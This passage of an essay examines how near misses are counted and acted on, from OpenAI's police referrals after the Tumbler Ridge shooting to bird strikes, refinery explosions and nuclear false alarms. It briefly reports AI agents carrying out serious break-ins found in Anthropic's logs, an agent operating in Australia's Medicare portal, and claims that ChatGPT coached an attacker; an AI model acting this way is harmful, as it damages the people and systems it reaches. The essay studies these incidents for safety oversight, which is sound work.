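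She also disclosed that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria for referrals. It had begun working with outside experts "several months" earlier, and under the new criteria it could refer users even if they did not discuss the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June.

If the criteria changed before the attack, a review of earlier bans might have found the account in time. O'Leary did not say exactly when they changed or whether staff had done such a review. It would have been much smaller than Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, because reviewers had already picked out the accounts. Her claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is harder to assess, because the company already knew what the user had gone on to do.

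In April OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

The law has changed more slowly. In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have procedures for crises involving violence or self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more. In September the province sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Survivors and witnesses are suing too. The province's attorney general also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

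Later that month, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

OpenAI now makes referrals regularly. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria increased the number. OpenAI also did not disclose which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the company referred at most about one user in a million that quarter.

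OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer. The police accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested in June. The referral came before that, so it was not one of the 200 it was meant to illustrate. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could matter to either side, because they might show how it interpreted his questions or whether it encouraged him.

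### Threat reports and the cases they leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also disclose some misuse in threat reports, which describe people and groups they have caught. Nimmo (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 networks since February 2024. The networks included scammers, hackers, covert political campaigns and governments that used AI to control their own populations.

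Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a near miss in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other operations, and OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent from them.

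Another case was closer to failed misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts only after the campaign had run, though it seems to have reached few people.

The companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's total of 40 networks excludes any that it disrupted but did not report publicly. Other companies can still learn what to look for from detailed cases, as other airlines might have from United's report in 1974, but these cases cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is or how often safeguards fail.

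A single misuse rate can mislead because a company knows how many users it has but not how many attempts it missed. One "network" may also be a few accounts or hundreds, and a better filter would raise the count, as closer inspection of gloves did at Fort Detrick. A company could still publish how many conversations it flagged, how many users it banned and how many it referred. Companies may also withhold these figures because a large number would make their products look dangerous, even if it mostly reflected careful monitoring.

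Even complete figures from one company would miss part of the problem. OpenAI found that attackers increasingly use several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos, while a video company might see a harmless-looking request without knowing about the campaign behind it.

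### The case against telling the police everything

People discuss violence with chatbots for many innocent reasons, such as writing a novel, trying to understand the news or describing something that happened to them. If any such conversation could reach the police, some people would stop asking, including some who wanted help with violent thoughts. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued that the companies should be more open rather than report more to the police.

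Wider reporting would also overwhelm the people receiving the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that nobody notices the serious ones. The FAA had a similar problem in Washington, where few of the pilots' reports about the airport concerned close calls with helicopters.

A further objection is that disclosure helps attackers. If OpenAI published the exact signs that lead to a referral, a careful user could avoid them. A detailed account of how someone nearly got past a filter could help the next person succeed. This is a strong argument for keeping methods and thresholds confidential, but a weak one for withholding totals, because knowing how many referrals OpenAI made doesn't help anyone evade detection.

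### Why most flags would be false

Even an accurate filter can lead to many false accusations when very few users are planning violence. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning violence. A filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 100,000 people. Only about 0.09% of the users it flags are planning violence.

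Reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose they clear 99% of the innocent users and correctly keep 90% of the planners.

| Stage | People planning violence | Innocent users | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Left after human review | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |

If the company referred everyone left after the review, police would investigate about 12 innocent people for each person planning violence, and would still hear nothing about 19 of the 100 planners.

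The result depends mainly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the share of users who are planners, here one in ten million. If the filter wrongly flagged only one innocent user in ten million, it would produce about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, so nearly half its flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. Few filters that try to infer intentions from conversation are likely to be that good.

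A supporter of wider referral could reply that the police already deal with many weak tips, and that preventing a massacre justifies 12 unnecessary visits. That is reasonable if each visit is brief and polite, but less convincing if suspicion leads to an arrest, as it did for the farmer in Brazil, who spent nearly eight weeks in custody over an accusation he denies.

A police referral therefore needs strong evidence about a particular person, but statistical reporting doesn't, because it names nobody. In the example, the company could publish the 100,090 flags, the 1,081 users left after review, and how many of them it banned or referred. Including the false alarms would be useful because a sudden increase might show that the filter had become worse.

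If OpenAI had published figures like these for 2025, legislators could have seen how many users it had banned for violence without referring them to the police. They could then have asked how staff made those decisions before the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place. The figures would not have identified the attacker or warned the police, because the attacker's account would only have been counted in the total.

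OpenAI already publishes comparable figures on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026. The centre reviews these reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI may file several reports about one user, so the total is not a count of offenders. The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, up from 10 in the previous six months. Readers can compare the two periods because OpenAI publishes this number regularly, but the page has no figures for violence bans or for referrals that OpenAI itself starts.

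OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027. The reports are to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", though Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

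## How many near misses go unreported

No single rate exists, because the share of near misses that is recorded depends on the hazard, how alarming the event was, and who would have to admit to it. In Manheim's survey, one biosafety officer guessed that the share at a single institution ranged from under 5% to over 95%, depending on whether select agents were involved.

Researchers can still estimate how many near misses go unreported for one kind of event at a time. They compare records, question the people involved, or search old files after something has gone wrong. Each method has typical errors, and researchers can often work out whether these make the estimate too high or too low.

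### Comparing two records

Suppose an airport has two records of near misses on its runways, one from pilots and one from controllers. Pilots reported 60 events, controllers reported 50, and 20 appear in both records, so together the records contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different events. The question is how many events neither group reported.

The controllers' record can be used to test the pilots'. Pilots reported 20 of the controllers' 50 events, or 40%. If pilots were equally likely to report the events that controllers missed, their 60 reports make up 40% of everything that happened, and the total is 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. In general, if the records contain A and B events and the true total is N, then overlap ÷ B should equal A ÷ N. Rearranging gives:

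N = (A × B) ÷ overlap = (60 × 50) ÷ 20 = 150

The records contain 90 of the 150 events, so 60 are in neither.

Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in a second catch have marks. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in Gaza, lists the formula's assumptions. The population must stay the same between the two counts, and every member must be equally likely to appear in a record. Appearing in one record must not affect the chance of appearing in the other, and nobody may confuse one member with another.

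Near misses rarely meet these conditions, because a frightening event is more likely than a mild one to reach both records. Suppose there were 300 near misses, 100 frightening and 200 mild. Pilots and controllers each report half of the frightening ones and a tenth of the mild ones, without consulting each other. Each record contains 70 events, and about 27 appear in both. The formula gives about 181, far below the true 300. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes this kind of underestimate as common in public health, where the same people tend to appear on both lists.

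Events that nobody noticed are an even bigger problem. If another thousand aircraft had come too close without anyone realising, the three numbers in the formula, and therefore the estimate, would be the same.

The formula can also overestimate the total. Pilots who have told their airline about an event may not bother to tell the regulator, which reduces the overlap. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) calls this negative dependence. A clerk may also fail to recognise that two reports describe the same event. If the clerk in the first example had matched only 10 of the 20 shared events, the estimate would have doubled to 300. Confidential reporting makes this mistake more likely because it removes details that identify the reporter, and those details also help to match the reports.

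Anthropic searched its logs twice. One search found three incidents, and the other found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4. That suggests the searches found every incident, but both relied on an AI model, so they could have missed the same ones.

### Bird strikes

Collisions between aircraft and birds are among the few events whose reporting rates researchers have estimated over several decades. Most do no damage, but in January 2009 geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet, which came down in the Hudson River. Airports can learn from harmless strikes that dangerous birds are living near their runways. The FAA encourages airports and airlines to report these strikes but has not generally required them to.

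*Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) compared the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's own records of birds entering its engines. The FAA had 128 of the manufacturer's 299 cases (43%) for 1990 to 1994, and 247 of 297 (83%) for 2004 to 2008. This comparison is the first step of the two-record method, which uses one record to check how complete the other is.

The 83% is probably too high for bird strikes in general. A bird in an engine is likely to lead to an inspection and paperwork, while a small bird that bounces off the fuselage may leave only a smear.

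Dolbeer's second method gave a much lower figure for the same years. He chose 27 airports with well-established programmes for controlling wildlife. They reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings, while other airports certificated for passenger service reported about 7. Dolbeer assumed that the 27 airports had reported every strike and that the true rate was the same everywhere. The average reported rate for all the airports, weighted by traffic, was 11.29, which on those assumptions means that 39% of strikes were reported.

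The weak point is the assumption that birds hit aircraft equally often everywhere, since an airport may have a good wildlife programme because it has a lot of birds. The 27 airports reported damaging strikes, which are harder to ignore, at 3.6 times the rate of other airports in the same states, and all strikes at 4.5 times the rate. Dolbeer took this as evidence that the other airports were more likely to report a strike if it did damage. But if the other airports reported nearly all their damaging strikes, most of the difference was real, and they were reporting roughly 80% of all their strikes rather than the 22% that Dolbeer's assumption implies.

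| Period | Estimated share of strikes in the FAA's database | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the 1990s | About 20% | Logs kept by three airlines and three airports |
| 1990–1994 | 43% | Engine manufacturer's records |
| 2004–2008 | 83% | Engine manufacturer's records |
| 2004–2008 | 39%, or 42% in a later study | For the 39%, comparison with 27 airports |
| 2009–2013 | 47% | Dolbeer's 2015 study |
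| 2009–2013 | 91% | The same study, for commercial aircraft at certificated airports |

The last two figures cover different parts of aviation, which may be why they look contradictory. Avionics Today (2015) gave the lower one in an article covering both commercial and general aviation, which includes private flying. The higher one, from the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), leaves out private aircraft and small airports, which report much less. Of the 2,560 general aviation airports that Dolbeer examined for 2004 to 2008, 85% reported no strikes.

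Later data suggest that reporting kept improving. Between 2000 and 2024, the rate of reported strikes at certificated airports more than tripled, while the rate of damaging strikes rose by only 4%. The average weight of the reported birds fell from 760 grams to 270. The FAA concludes that the industry now records many small birds it used to ignore. Airports have also become better at keeping large birds away, which would reduce the damage and the average weight, so better reporting may not explain the whole change.

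Dolbeer thought even a 39% reporting rate was enough to follow national trends and identify the most dangerous species, so he advised against making reports compulsory. He repeated that advice in 2015 (AIN, 2015). He thought the system's main deficiency was that individual airports that reported nothing had no record of which birds their aircraft were hitting.

### Asking pilots directly

In 1997 NASA began developing a telephone survey of pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) traces the idea to a White House commission on aviation safety. Interviewers called a sample of pilots and asked how often they had experienced particular events. They also asked how much each pilot had flown, which gave the survey a denominator for calculating event rates that voluntary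 reports lack. Contractors surveyed 29,000 pilots between 2001 and the end of 2004, according to SpaceNews.

In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that pilots surveyed by NASA had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions as other government systems had recorded. NASA had withheld the results for fear of alarming the public and hurting airlines' profits, according to Claims Journal (2008). It released the responses that December, but AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) found them so heavily redacted that useful conclusions were difficult to draw. NASA said it did not intend to analyse them, and a House committee then asked GAO to do so.

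The higher count is plausible, at least for bird strikes. If the FAA's database contained 39% of them, the true number was about two and a half times the official one. There was no comparable check for near collisions, so this does not show that the survey was right about those.

Experts disagreed about the quality of the data. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) judged the project's design appropriate but said that problems with sampling and other matters complicated the analysis. According to Wood's *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009), the National Research Council was harsher, concluding that nobody should use the survey to measure safety rates or trends. Robert Dodd and Jon Krosnick, who had worked on the survey, defended it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* gives evidence for their view, including that NASA spent $11 million on the project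 and that roughly 80% of pilots agreed to take part.

A high response rate makes it less likely that only pilots with a grievance answered, but it does not correct errors in their memories. A pilot may remember a frightening event from last year as having happened last month, which would inflate the count. Surveys can also count near collisions twice, because each one involves two flights. If a survey finds that one flight in 10,000 came too close to another airliner, in a country with ten million flights a year, that makes 1,000 flights but only 500 near collisions.

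Surveys can therefore overstate the number of events, while voluntary reports usually understate it. A survey that overstated the number by the same proportion every year could still have shown whether near collisions were becoming more common. NASA handed the project to a pilots' union in 2005, and the union replaced the telephone interviews with cheaper internet surveys.

### Searching the files after a disaster

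On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for several hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through emergency valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a chimney open to the air. It came out of the top of the chimney, and its vapour ignited.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) documents eight earlier serious incidents with the same drum between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and in six the system released a vapour cloud at or near the ground that could have exploded if ignited. BP and Amoco, the previous owner, investigated only three of the eight.

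The first of these incidents, in February 1994, closely resembled the 2005 explosion. Staff overfilled another tower in the same unit because a faulty gauge misled them, as happened again in 2005. They shut the unit down and sprayed the area with water until the release stopped. Nobody kept a central record of such events, so managers could not see how often the drum had released flammable vapour.

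BP also had a computer program that was supposed to report when equipment went outside its operating limits, but nobody had activated the reporting feature. Even if someone had, the program would not have flagged earlier start-ups with too much liquid in the tower that overflowed in 2005, because it had no upper limit for that tower's liquid level.

The companies did not investigate five of the eight incidents, which is strong evidence about this refinery but weak evidence about refineries in general. The Board searched the site's history because the site had exploded, and it could find only events that had left some evidence. Without similar searches at refineries that have not exploded, it is hard to know whether eight incidents in about ten years was unusual. Radar data from Washington and the AI companies' logs are better for judging how common near misses are, because machines recorded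 both the dangerous events and the ordinary ones.

### What official databases leave out

The European Union has had a database of major chemical accidents since 1982. The database also accepts reports of near misses. According to the Joint Research Centre's *About eMARS*, its purpose is to share lessons that could prevent accidents or limit their effects. The European Environment Agency took over responsibility for the database in January 2026.

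The share of near misses in this database does not measure how common they are. Under EU law, countries must report accidents above set thresholds, but their authorities decide which near misses are technically interesting enough to report. A low share could mean that near misses are rare, that companies do not tell the authorities about them, or that the authorities do not think them worth reporting.

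Dutch data give some idea of what the thresholds exclude. A presentation for the Joint Research Centre (2018) describes a national database of 330 leaks of hazardous substances between 2004 and 2018. Only about 10% of them met the criteria for the European database. The Dutch researchers also had records of 59 near misses from a single company. In Italy, inspectors have collected some 4,000 documents on accidents, near misses and lesser anomalies from plants covered by the same EU law. Many near misses are therefore recorded, but engineers in other countries may have no way to read about them.

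### Why a fixed ratio does not work

Under-reporting would be much easier to estimate if every serious accident came with a known number of near misses. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance specialist, proposed different ratios, including 600 harmless events for each serious injury. By Heinrich's ratio, a factory with two major injuries should have had about 600 accidents without injury. If its log listed 60, then 90% would be missing.

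The FAA's wildlife data show why this calculation is unreliable. Between 1990 and 2024, the database recorded about 15 harmless bird strikes for every damaging one, but nearly five damaging deer strikes for every harmless one. A ratio based on birds would be badly wrong for deer, even at the same airport.

Ratios calculated from reports also change when people report more, so they are an unreliable way to estimate how many incidents go unreported. The share of reported wildlife strikes that caused damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, and much of that fall probably came from better reporting of harmless strikes.

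A fixed ratio can also encourage managers to believe that preventing small accidents will prevent disasters in the same proportion. The Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for focusing at Texas City on personal safety, such as preventing falls, and not enough on preventing major fires and leaks. Preventing falls would not have fixed the inaccurate gauge on the tower. Heinrich's idea is more reasonable when minor and serious accidents share a cause. For example, someone who keeps slipping on the same wet step may eventually break a leg.

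### Histories that nobody survived

The Board studied Texas City because a disaster had happened there, but historians of nuclear false alarms are limited to studying a past in which no alarm led to nuclear war.

Suppose there were 1,000 versions of the Cold War, and in half of them a false alarm created a 50% chance of war, so that 250 versions ended in war. Assume that no historians survive such a war. In the remaining 750 versions, historians search the archives and find a grave close call in 250 of them, or a third, although one occurred in half of the original 1,000. Better archives would not correct this error, because the missing cases are in the versions with no historians.

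The size of the error depends on how dangerous the alarms were. If each had only a 1% chance of causing war, five versions would end. Historians would find a close call in 495 of the other 995, or 49.7%, which is close to the true figure of 50%. The record is therefore most misleading about the most dangerous events. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

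It is harder to say what survival proves. The chance of getting through ten grave alarms without war is about 90% if each carries a 1% risk, but only 11% if each carries a 20% risk, so peace seems to be evidence that the risk was low. One objection is that anyone who can ask about the risk must have survived, however high it was. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests a reply. A prisoner who survives shots from 50 marksmen could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

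Leslie's reply seems right, but it supports only a weak conclusion. Decades without nuclear war are evidence against a very high risk per alarm, but we cannot use them to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Some people would also probably survive a real nuclear war and could study its causes, so the bias is smaller than in the example.

Researchers can reduce the problem by counting events that were unlikely to cause war on their own, such as sensor faults and routine alarms, because these would appear in nearly every version of history. The Senate's count of warning conferences is useful for this reason, but it cannot show how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail together.

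| Sector | Method | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes | Comparison with an engine manufacturer's records | The FAA had 43% of cases in 1990–1994 and 83% in 2004–2008 | Engine strikes are more likely to reach both records |
| Bird strikes | Comparison with 27 airports that have strong wildlife programmes | Airports reported about 39% of strikes in 2004–2008 | The 27 airports may have had more birds |
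| US aviation | Telephone survey of pilots | At least twice as many of some events as official systems recorded | Sampling problems, faulty memories and double counting |
| Helicopters near Washington | Review of radar data | 85 very close encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | Radar cannot show whether the pilots saw each other |
| Texas City refinery | Search of old files after an explosion | The owners investigated 3 of 8 serious incidents | One site, studied because it exploded |
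| Dutch chemical plants | Comparison of a national database with EU criteria | About 10% of 330 leaks qualified for the EU database | Covers leaks, so it gives no rate for near misses |
| Biological laboratories | Survey of biosafety officers | 82% thought something discouraged reporting | Opinions from a small group, with a low response rate |
| US nuclear warnings | Senate count of conferences | 147 conferences on possible threats in 18 months | Leaves out computer faults, and no history that ended in war can be studied |
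| Anthropic's AI agents | Search of about 481 million transcripts | Four serious break-ins | An AI model may miss unfamiliar kinds of incident |

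## Why some near misses led to reform and others did not

Similarly alarming near misses had very different results. NORAD had a separate test centre running ten months after a simulated attack appeared on its live screens. The FAA kept a helicopter route under a landing path for more than a decade after its own controllers proposed moving it because of a near collision.

| Near miss | Who noticed | Who heard, and when | Did a disaster follow? | What changed |
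|---|---|---|---|---|
| United flight at Dulles, 1974 | The crew | United and FAA staff at Dulles before the crash; the public up to 13 months later | Yes, after six weeks | Approach rules and a national reporting system, after the crash |
| Helicopters near Washington, 2013–2024 | Pilots, controllers and radar | The FAA at the time; the public got the radar totals in March 2025 | Yes, in January 2025 | The FAA moved the route after the collision |
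| Goldsboro bombs, 1961 | Weapons engineers | The government within weeks; the public got an engineer's memo after 52 years | No | Safer bombs from 1977, slow changes to older ones |
| NORAD's false warnings, 1979–1980 | Duty officers | Commanders within minutes; the public within days | No | A test centre and better message checks within months |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | The duty officer | His superiors at once; the public in the 1990s | No | A cross-check between satellites |
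| Brucella at Texas A&M, 2006 | The infected researcher | The university after two months; the CDC after 14 | No | The CDC stopped the work, and the university paid $1 million |
| Live anthrax from Dugway, up to 2015 | A company that received it | The CDC at once, but 12 years after the shipments began | No | A 2017 rule that laboratories must validate how they kill germs |
| Leaks and a warning at Institute, 1980–1984 | Company staff | Managers at the time; the public in early 1985 | Yes, at Bhopal | Two federal laws, mainly because of Bhopal |
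| Explosion near the MIC tank at Institute, 2008 | Everyone nearby | Everyone at once, though Bayer tried to keep details private | No, but the explosion itself killed two workers | Congress limited the use of secrecy labels, and Bayer gave up MIC |
| ChatGPT user banned in 2025 | OpenAI's software and reviewers | The police after the killings, more than seven months later | Yes | Direct contacts with the police and a bill in Parliament |
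| AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, from its logs | The Australian government after 83 days | No | Australia closed the portal and opened an inquiry |

The obvious explanations for these differences are publicity, a later disaster, an outside witness, an official who could act, and a cheap remedy. Each fits several cases but has at least one clear exception.

### Reform in secret, and inaction in public

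Reform did not require publicity. Soviet engineers corrected their satellite system years before the public knew it had failed. Within weeks of the Goldsboro accident, Sandia's investigators recommended faster removal of the cords that had pulled safety pins out of the bombs, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Engineers went on to develop the strong and weak links while the Air Force's public account was still that there had been no danger.

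Secrecy probably slowed the work, though. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote that seven kinds of weapon carried by aircraft needed modification or retirement. Sandia's staff showed officials a board of weapon parts they had burned and crushed. William Stevens, a Sandia safety manager, described the government's response as "mostly delaying actions" in a later history of the dispute, which the National Security Archive obtained. He recalled that some defence officials saw the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. One of the disputed weapons stayed on alert bombers until the Washington Post ran its story in 1990. A senator had also taken an interest and laboratory directors had testified, so it is unclear how much the story achieved by itself.

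Publicity and nearly complete records did not guarantee reform either. Dugway kept shipping anthrax for 11 months after the CDC's similar accident made national news. A captain's report of passing 300 feet above a helicopter near Washington was in a public database before the collision there. The FAA had that report and nearly every other relevant record.

### Disasters and outside witnesses

In all four cases where a disaster followed the near miss, the main reforms came after the disaster. The pattern is clearest for new laws and institutions, such as NASA's reporting system and the right-to-know law. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* describes how Bhopal forced the chemical industry to ask whether its methods could prevent major disasters. It also quotes Trevor Kletz, a chemical safety expert, who thought accidents happen "because we do not use the knowledge that is available".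 Union Carbide's unshared survey is an example of such unused knowledge.

Reform does not require a disaster, however, since NORAD, the Soviet Union and the CDC all made changes without one. Disasters can also produce poor explanations. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, which examines what four groups learned from the 1994 sinking of the ferry Estonia, distinguishes two qualities people want in an explanation. A valid explanation helps them predict and control events, and a reliable one is public, stable and shared. The story that a technician loaded the wrong tape at NORAD in 1979 has been public and popular for decades, but it is apparently a distortion. After a disaster, the pressure to agree on what happened could make such mistakes more likely.

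Whether a near miss came to light depended mostly on whether someone outside the organization noticed it. Texas A&M did not disclose the infection until a campaign group found it in the university's records, and Dugway's error continued until a customer grew the bacteria. Outsiders sometimes have better information than the responsible authority. The LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) gives the example of undertakers, who may notice an unusual pattern of deaths before a government department does.

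Witnesses had less influence over what happened next. People living around the Institute plant knew about its MIC from 1984 and campaigned against it, but Bayer announced only in 2011 that it would give up the chemical. Anthropic changed its tests after finding its first three break-ins, even though none of the victims it had reached had noticed anything.

### Who could act, and at what price

The best explanation is that near misses led to reform when somebody had both the power to order a change and a duty to respond. The CDC stopped Texas A&M's Brucella work the same month it learned of the infection. Near Washington, the FAA had the power to move the route, but nobody had the job of deciding how many close encounters were too many.

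Stevens's history describes a hazard that led to reform, though it was not a near miss. A secret safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the shielding around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for nuclear weapons, thought they were inadequate. A senior Pentagon official agreed, and the Navy had to make further changes across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars. The National Security Archive adds that Shay got a pay rise for his safety work.

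A formal duty can go unfulfilled, as the FAA's missing chart reviews showed. Senior Pentagon officials were responsible for the old warheads and still delayed. The Polaris case differed because Shay worked for a different agency from the people whose answer he was judging, and could refuse to accept it. This may be an important condition for reform, but very few examples support it. It is also easier to identify the responsible official after a reform than to say in advance who that person would be.

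Cost helps explain which of NORAD's repairs came first. Engineers changed a message format within months, while replacing the computers took more than a decade. But cost doesn't explain why the FAA refused to print three hotspots on a chart, since printing them would have been far cheaper than the Navy's work on Polaris.

### Why an escape can feel like a success

Some people knew about a near miss, had the power to act and still did nothing. Tinsley, who has studied such decisions for many years, accepts that bad leadership is sometimes to blame but thinks more basic psychology is also involved.

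In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read one version of the case, in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. If an employer judges people this way, a manager who was lucky has little reason to report the near miss or to behave differently next time.

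Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affected people's own choices. In one experiment, participants decided each day how to operate a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone received information about past failures, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often than the other.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. It can be reasonable to conclude that a bridge is stronger than people feared if it holds up under ten overloaded lorries, but this kind of reasoning did not account for their results. The researchers speculate that the feeling comes from association (the last attempt went well) and the estimate from following rules. If so, giving a manager better statistics might correct the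 estimate without changing the feeling.

The wording of a report may also affect whether a near miss leads to reform. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared two ways of describing a near miss, using situations such as a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

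Officials drew different lessons from the nuclear accidents. Robert McNamara, defense secretary at the time of Goldsboro, later said that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a fire or crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and wait for better weapons. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their advice in principle in 1979, but those four weapons remained a concern afterwards.

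These officials had other motives, including cost and military readiness, so the experiments do not prove that psychology caused the delay. The experiments do show that people can draw a reassuring lesson from a near miss even when they have no budget to defend and no colleagues to embarrass.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern in real organisations, studying 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts of events such as accidents. Their model included fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own record at other times, so consistent differences in safety between airlines could not produce the result.

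Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning. Newswise gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples of near misses that airlines took seriously. Airlines paid less attention when an aircraft rolled along the runway instead of staying still, because such events had not yet led to an accident.

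Southwest Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after a steep, fast approach to a short runway. It went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without trouble. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* uses the flight to illustrate the danger of "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong.

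Airlines have a reasonable defence for not investigating every crew error. Studies that Madsen cites found at least one potentially hazardous crew error on 68% of commercial flights. In a country with ten million flights a year, that would be 6.8 million flights to investigate, and most of the errors would not lead to an accident. The study's failure to find an improvement also does not prove that airlines learned nothing, because accidents are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect.

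It is often unclear which events deserve attention, even with good data. Taxiway surveillance recorded eight near collisions in a month at Kennedy airport, 21 at Atlanta and six at Minneapolis-St Paul. But aircraft came near each other much more often at Atlanta, and the share of those encounters that were near collisions was about 11% lower there. Georgetown University reports that it was 31% higher, which does not match the counts it gives. The researchers ask whether such figures reflect greater danger or greater skill at keeping aircraft close together.

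Washington does not fit the airline study neatly. A midair collision is one of the most obvious dangers in aviation, but FAA staff classified none of the 874 encounters they examined as a near collision, so the events were never put in the category that people tend to learn from. Helicopters close to airliners had also become an ordinary sight, with 13 encounters a day under a loose definition.

### Blame and secrecy inside organisations

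In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan offered an explanation that depends less on how individuals think, comparing two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents through backups, training and learning from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems, and that internal politics stops organisations from learning properly. Sagan tested both theories against the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 near Thule, Greenland. He also looked at later events, such as a 1973 nuclear alert, to see whether the armed forces had corrected their mistakes.

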